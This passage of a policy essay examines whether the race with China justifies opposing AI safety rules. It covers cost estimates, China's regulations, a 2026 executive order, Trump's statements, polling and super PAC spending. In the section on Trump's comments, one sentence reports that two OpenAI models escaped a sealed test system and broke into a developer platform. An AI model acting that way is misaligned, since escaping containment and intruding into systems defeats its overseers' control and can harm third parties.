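American legislators have also gone beyond the rules whose costs he estimated. Illinois's requirement for independent auditors is roughly what he expected, but he did not consider the draft that Ted Cruz was negotiating in September, under which the government could block a model's release. The effect of that power would depend on how long officials took to decide, which is hard to express as a percentage of training costs. A one-month wait, for example, would use up a sixth of a six-month lead.

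### What Rohit Krishnan thinks the estimate leaves out

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), the essayist Rohit Krishnan, who is not the White House adviser, agrees with most of Alexander's points, including that some critics of safety rules argue in bad faith. He thinks chip embargoes are probably good, and notes that DeepSeek's founder has called access to chips his biggest obstacle. But he disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure, arguing that Alexander counted only the costs that are easy to see.

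His main objection is that safety work cannot be separated from the rest of a company's work. A test that costs little may still make engineers wait for approval, explain themselves to lawyers and change their plans. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He thinks the department slows the company down by much more than 2.5 percent.

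The example is only suggestive, because Rohit Krishnan does not measure the slowdown and grants that the lawyers also prevent enough trouble for Facebook to think them worthwhile. He also points out that the big AI companies already spend enormous sums on testing their models. This supports Alexander's argument, because a law adds only the cost of things a company would not otherwise have done. For a developer that already runs the tests, the added cost may be mostly paperwork and legal risk.

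The most serious omission is delay. Alexander's 1 percent includes some, but he based that on a few conversations. Amodei says AI has done more of the work of building its successors since the summer of 2026, so losing a month of research may now set a developer back further than it did before. The effect depends on what the law delays. A test before release delays customers' access, but the developer can keep using the model internally and training the next one. It also delays Chinese competitors, who can't copy the model until they have access to it. A test before training, or before a company may use a model for its own research, would slow the research itself.

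Rohit Krishnan also warns that AI rules may only get stricter over time. After the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, sensible precautions led to regulatory systems that kept growing. Illinois's addition of auditors partly supports this, but Colorado and New York have both softened their AI laws.

His worry about talent is weaker. He doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be interested in more compliance work. A reader who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want to build AGI with some care and many had moved to Anthropic.

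The two writers differ most over how much speed matters. Rohit Krishnan reasons that if AI improves itself and the race is close, every month matters and a law that meaningfully slows American developers is a disaster. If progress is gradual, the winner may be whoever puts AI to use fastest, and the important question is whether rules hinder hospitals and factories. He also doubts that China will stay uninterested in superintelligence, because the Communist Party can redirect money quickly. He concludes that people should argue about particular rules rather than safety regulation in general, and says most current proposals do not yet seem to threaten the American position.

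Alexander makes a similar distinction. He thinks China's best chance in the race lies in applying AI, and that Colorado's original law could have done real harm to the US in that area. It required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year and to offer appeals against automated decisions. Such duties burden a small business more than a safety test burdens OpenAI. The race argument is therefore stronger against laws on the everyday use of AI than against the frontier-model laws that the industry's super PAC chose to attack.

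Some safety measures may help the United States compete. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Alexander also expected safety advocates to push for chip tracking, which would make smuggling harder. A year later the Chip Security Act, which includes location tracking, was heading for inclusion in the defence bill as a measure against China.

### When the race replaces the sum

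Regulators normally weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. Suppose safety tests add 2 percent, or $500 million, to the cost of a $25 billion training run. If an AI disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the tests would pay for themselves by reducing its probability by half a percentage point. Losing two days of lead would also count as a cost, and people can argue about how large it is.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that talk of a race prevents this kind of weighing. They accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but object that race talk turns a limited benefit into an absolute requirement. Governments balance technological leadership against public safety when they regulate medicines, cars and coal-fired power stations, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to exempt AI. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that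 the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth compares two risks, but he treats the result as settled for military AI in general, before anyone has looked at a particular system.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that developing AI faster gives a country less of an advantage than it seems to. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. By contrast, countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. If that is right, a government that wants to keep its lead should care more about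 chips and chipmaking machines than about saving its developers a few weeks of testing.

The argument is weaker if AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. They may be right, but someone who sees even a modest chance of runaway improvement will put a high value on a short lead. That value can be counted, but it does not justify leaving out the danger of losing control of the same technology.

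*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by law professor Gilad Abiri, accepts national security as a goal but questions whether deregulation serves it. Deregulation does so only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes, and Abiri doubts all three conditions.

On the first, he cites a public ranking in which users compare two models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing power. On the MMLU test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Gaps on a test always narrow as the leaders approach full marks, so the MMLU figure overstates the convergence. Still, the convergence is a problem for Alexander as well as for the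 deregulators, because it suggests that a big lead in chips produces a smaller lead in models than he assumes.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws mainly on other industries for its evidence about how much rules burden companies. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40 percent sooner than through the usual process, and raised more money. But the regulator chose which firms took part, and a voluntary testing scheme is quite different from a compulsory check. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. But Abiri also cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

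Abiri's figures for medicines show how a lesson from another industry can mislead. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster. But a 9.9-month review would last longer than the entire American lead in AI. Drug companies can accept the delay because patents protect them while they wait, but AI developers have no such protection. These cases support Abiri's claim that how a rule is designed matters more than whether it exists, but they do not show that AI rules have no drawbacks.

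### China's own rules

When David Sacks praised the repeal of Biden's executive order, he said China would "obviously not" restrain its own companies. But China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force since August 2023. They require providers to file details of their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Biden's order mainly required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it did not require official approval for a chatbot.

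The Chinese rules have delayed companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished their assessment. A delay of that length matters because Chinese models trailed American ones by about six months in 2026. Later, once companies knew what documents to supply, most leading models cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

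Beijing also worries about the burden its rules place on developers. The final version of the 2023 rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its requirement that AI output be accurate, which no developer could have met. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency in other respects may give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. The rules apply to products for the public, so a Chinese developer can train a powerful model for internal use without the same checks. Much of what officials look for is political content, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

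The comparison therefore refutes the assumption that Chinese developers compete without regulation. China has come within about half a year of the American frontier with far fewer chips, while requiring approvals that no American state has imposed. If rules decided the race, China's stricter ones should have left it further behind. The comparison does not show that China is safer or that strict rules are harmless.

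### What an inconsistency can show

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan can consistently defend selling chips while opposing safety rules if AGI is not close and the competition is for customers. But the same premise weakens their case against testing the largest models. A delay of days or weeks at the frontier would not decide that competition, and foreign customers may prefer a product that someone has checked. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for overseeing AI, told the Axios summit that America's effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. She has a commercial interest in that claim, but it fits a race for market share. Someone who believes that America must not lose even a little ground should oppose the chip sales first, because they could shrink its lead far more than testing would.

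Alexander tests two other defences of the sales by applying the same reasoning to safety rules. Some people say that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more resourceful, so controls backfire. He asks them whether America should therefore adopt very strict safety rules to make its own engineers more resourceful, and says they quickly lose interest. Others say that too large an American lead would alarm Beijing into working harder. Anyone who wants to keep the lead small for that reason cannot consistently object to safety rules because they would shrink it.

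Supporters of chip controls have to be consistent too. If it matters so much that China might gain several months from Nvidia's chips, then losing several months to regulation would also matter. Amodei and Alexander can reply that the rules they support cause delays of days rather than months. That reply is consistent if the estimate is right, but it would not apply to a slow federal licensing system.

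None of this shows what anyone privately believes. Nvidia's income from chip sales is enough to explain its lobbying, but Huang may also sincerely think those sales keep America ahead. Officials may use "race" in different senses without noticing, or support both policies because different allies asked for them. Most have probably never compared the two policies' downsides. Axios called the race an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any position on AI policy, but people can still make the argument in good faith.

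The inconsistency damages the argument, whatever the motive. An official who accepts a smaller lead over China in return for chip sales and 15 percent of the revenue has agreed that the lead can be traded for other things, and so needs a reason not to trade some of it for safety.

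## How far the argument moved politicians and voters

Members of Congress from both parties talk about beating China. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI and gave the race as his reason, but he signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. Most voters prefer safety rules to a bigger lead over China when pollsters make them choose, though few researchers have tested whether hearing about the race changes voters' minds.

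### What senators heard and repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building it. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

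William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to balance security worries against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the technology company Deep Media, warned them against copying China's state-driven regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Leach argues that such talk makes light regulation seem patriotic and shuts out criticism.

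The study shows that executives and senators used similar language, but not that the senators got it from the executives. Leach chose representative quotations without counting them, and did not compare what senators thought before and after the hearings. Some quotations also fit badly with the idea that this language ruled out regulation. Gupta said in the same passage that "something needs to be done", and Coons's concern for democratic values is compatible with a strict law. Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In the study's list, eight of the 21 belong to the industry alone and five more had past or present ties to it, a majority but not an overwhelming one.

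By May 2025 Republicans and Democrats shared the goal of beating China in AI, but this did little to settle their disagreements about policy. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, both endorsed the goal at a hearing that month. Less than two months later, Cantwell was among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz had promoted as a way to win the race.

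Members of Congress can cite the AI race with China in support of almost any policy, and they seem to use it mainly as an extra reason for what they already wanted to do. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, used a similar argument about China at a hearing on broadband permits. ArcaMax quotes an observer named Khawam, who accepts that the competition is real but says people use the narrative "to unlock" other policies, such as preemption, faster construction, federal purchasing and export controls. Khawam thinks each should be judged on its own merits.

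### The executive order of May 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. White House officials then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it told federal agencies to strengthen their defences, but it also invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the draft about as mild as a serious government response could be. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

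The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI, also lobbied Trump against the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the review.

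Journalists heard other explanations. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several chief executives could not attend. Trump may therefore have publicly cited China for a decision he would have made anyway, or Sacks may have succeeded because he gave Trump, who already disliked regulation, a patriotic reason to reject it.

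Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, while some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". If the China argument was decisive in May, it gained the order's opponents a twelve-day delay and a shorter voluntary review.

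Security fears could also outweigh the race argument. That same June, the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar. It used export control law because it had no AI safety law. The ban interfered with a leading American developer far more than the order did, and Trump's officials imposed it while he was promising to protect the country's lead.

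### From "looking at controls" to a "hoax"

OpenAI disclosed that in July two of its strongest models escaped a sealed test system and broke into a platform for AI developers. Asked about the incident for The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at Controls* (2026), Trump said "We're looking at controls" but that he did not want restrictions that would put America "second to China". He also said China had "virtually no controls", although its developers have had to pass security assessments since 2023.

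On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said "we can put guardrails" on AI. The next day he called the danger a hoax and listed it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ, and argued that any slowdown would squander the lead over China. He repeated the hoax claim in a phone call to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was live on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles.

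The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'* reports that in that call Trump treated China as a culprit as well as a rival, blaming it and politicians for spreading the fears. Although a rival would certainly like America to slow down alone, the warnings that started the argument came from Amodei and researchers at his company. Amodei is also among the loudest opponents of selling advanced chips to China.

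Sacks's response fits the race argument poorly. He told the AI companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible." But a voluntary slowdown by the leading American developers would reduce the country's lead by as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so Sacks evidently objected more to regulation than to lost time. He also accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, which is a reasonable worry but unrelated to China.

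Congressional leaders were less dismissive than Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails", provided that America kept its edge over China, and said that losing it would threaten national security. Superville and Tang report that Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow AI development. Neither offered concrete steps. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The race argument had helped keep the government's approach voluntary, but it had not persuaded Trump's own officials to ignore the subject.

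### The attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel

Earlier in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". In a post quoted by Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

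Kelly's accusation could be partly true without counting against Sanders. Foreign governments do try to exploit American disputes, but Americans have their own reasons for disliking data centres. In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), 70 percent of respondents opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Whether Sanders's proposal is good depends on what each country would have to do and whether the other could verify compliance, not on the nationality of the people beside him.

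Bessent's point is stronger, because if one country writes the first workable safety standard, others may well adopt it. But that is an argument for having an American standard, and Bessent was reportedly among those in the White House who wanted Trump to sign the May order. Talking to Chinese scientists does not prevent Washington from writing such a standard. The week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

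Critics of the race narrative replied that it leaves no room for such talks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning, and that they answer that AI is winning and neither country is ready for it. In September, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, said he hoped people in China building the same technology would agree to slow down together with the Americans.

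Despite the attacks, Trump agreed to a dialogue with Beijing that September. The attacks may matter more for people with less protection than a president or a well-known senator. An official or young researcher who sees colleagues described as tools of Beijing has a reason to decline the next invitation to meet, and there would be no record of the lost meeting.

### What voters say when they have to choose

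Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 U.S. adults in June and found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, while 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. The first view was more common among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey that asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, and concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race.

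Questions like these mention no trade-off, so they cannot show what people would give up for the lead. Polls that do mention one get different results. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most respondents wanted stricter rules for AI when made to choose, even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. In *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), respondents put keeping Americans safe from AI above keeping the country ahead of China, by a margin of 15 points.

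Much of this polling comes from groups that want regulation, and they choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute, whose 2024 results TIME published, found that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without rules to compete with China. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing of models before release. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology in a survey paid for by a coalition of artists and musicians who want to protect their copyrights.

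But pollsters without that agenda have found a similar preference. A Fox News poll in May found that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and that voters ranked protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties, and that 19 percent preferred policies that allow it.

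The same group provides the best polling evidence that the China argument works to some extent. Its researchers also presented people with the objection that limits at home might let China become the world leader in AI. They report that this threat "can soften support" for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. It is believable that the warning persuades some people but that rapid development starts with too little support to reach a majority.

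In Pew Research Center's survey, three times as many people said that China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Most experts would say the United States is ahead, at least for the best models. The public therefore already overestimates Chinese AI, yet it still tends to favour limits on American AI, so voters do not seem to be rejecting the race argument out of a belief that America is safely ahead.

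The wording of a poll question can also change whether fear of China counts for or against caution. The 2024 pollsters tried a second version of their question that presented more secure models as the ones that protected against Chinese competition, so a voter who feared China could choose caution. Safety advocates have learned to argue this way too, for instance by describing safeguards as a way to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

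### Few experiments test the argument itself

Few good experiments have tested whether race talk persuades people. Polls show what people prefer, but to measure persuasion, researchers must warn a randomly chosen group about China, leave the rest unwarned, and then ask everyone the same question about, say, mandatory safety tests. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the warning. Detecting a modest effect takes a large sample, because even with 1,000 people split evenly, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points.

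The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides partial evidence of how far the argument moved voters. Its pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, and worded several questions in more than one way. Voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Including the objections is fairer than just asking whether people like safety, but small wording effects would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

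The closest experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey published in 2019. Researchers gave people different messages about competition with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China on AI risks. Most of the messages had little effect on the answers. The exception was a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. This suggests that talk of danger may persuade people more than talk of rivalry does. But the researchers asked about military spending rather than safety laws, and they did so years before ChatGPT, when few people had firm opinions about AI.

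*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger recent experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose between imaginary sets of rules whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters to them. People in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. On average they also preferred international rules to national ones, which weakens the claim by politicians that voters want their country to act alone. However, the researchers did not ask about rivalry with China or tell respondents that a rival might ignore the rules, which is the objection a hawk would raise.

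### Money and the midterm elections

Even if voters are hard to persuade, companies can still try to influence which politicians get elected. Leading the Future, the super PAC that had used the China argument against New York's RAISE Act, raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on candidates for state office elsewhere.

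Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, their executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Its list of donors includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The center compares this spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily to prevent strict regulation.

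That total includes money from both sides of the dispute over safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. Voters in some districts therefore saw opposing advertisements paid for by rival AI companies. Anthropic also warns about China, so the contest was partly between donors who all wanted America to stay ahead but disagreed about whether safety laws would prevent that.

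Politicians found other subjects more useful. At an event in September, Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI with plans for safety, protecting children and helping people who lose their jobs. Republican candidates faced a divided party. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to test and approve powerful models before their release. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO for *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that having no regulation is best.

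By September, data centres had helped make AI a major campaign issue. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties worried about lost farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills, and that politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, which Trump still supported. At most, warnings about China give people a reason to put up with higher electricity bills.

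A super PAC's record of wins and losses is weak evidence of whether its message persuaded voters. The PAC can back candidates who were likely to win anyway, and voters have many other reasons for their choices. A better test would be to show one group of voters an advertisement with the warning about China and a similar group the same advertisement without it.
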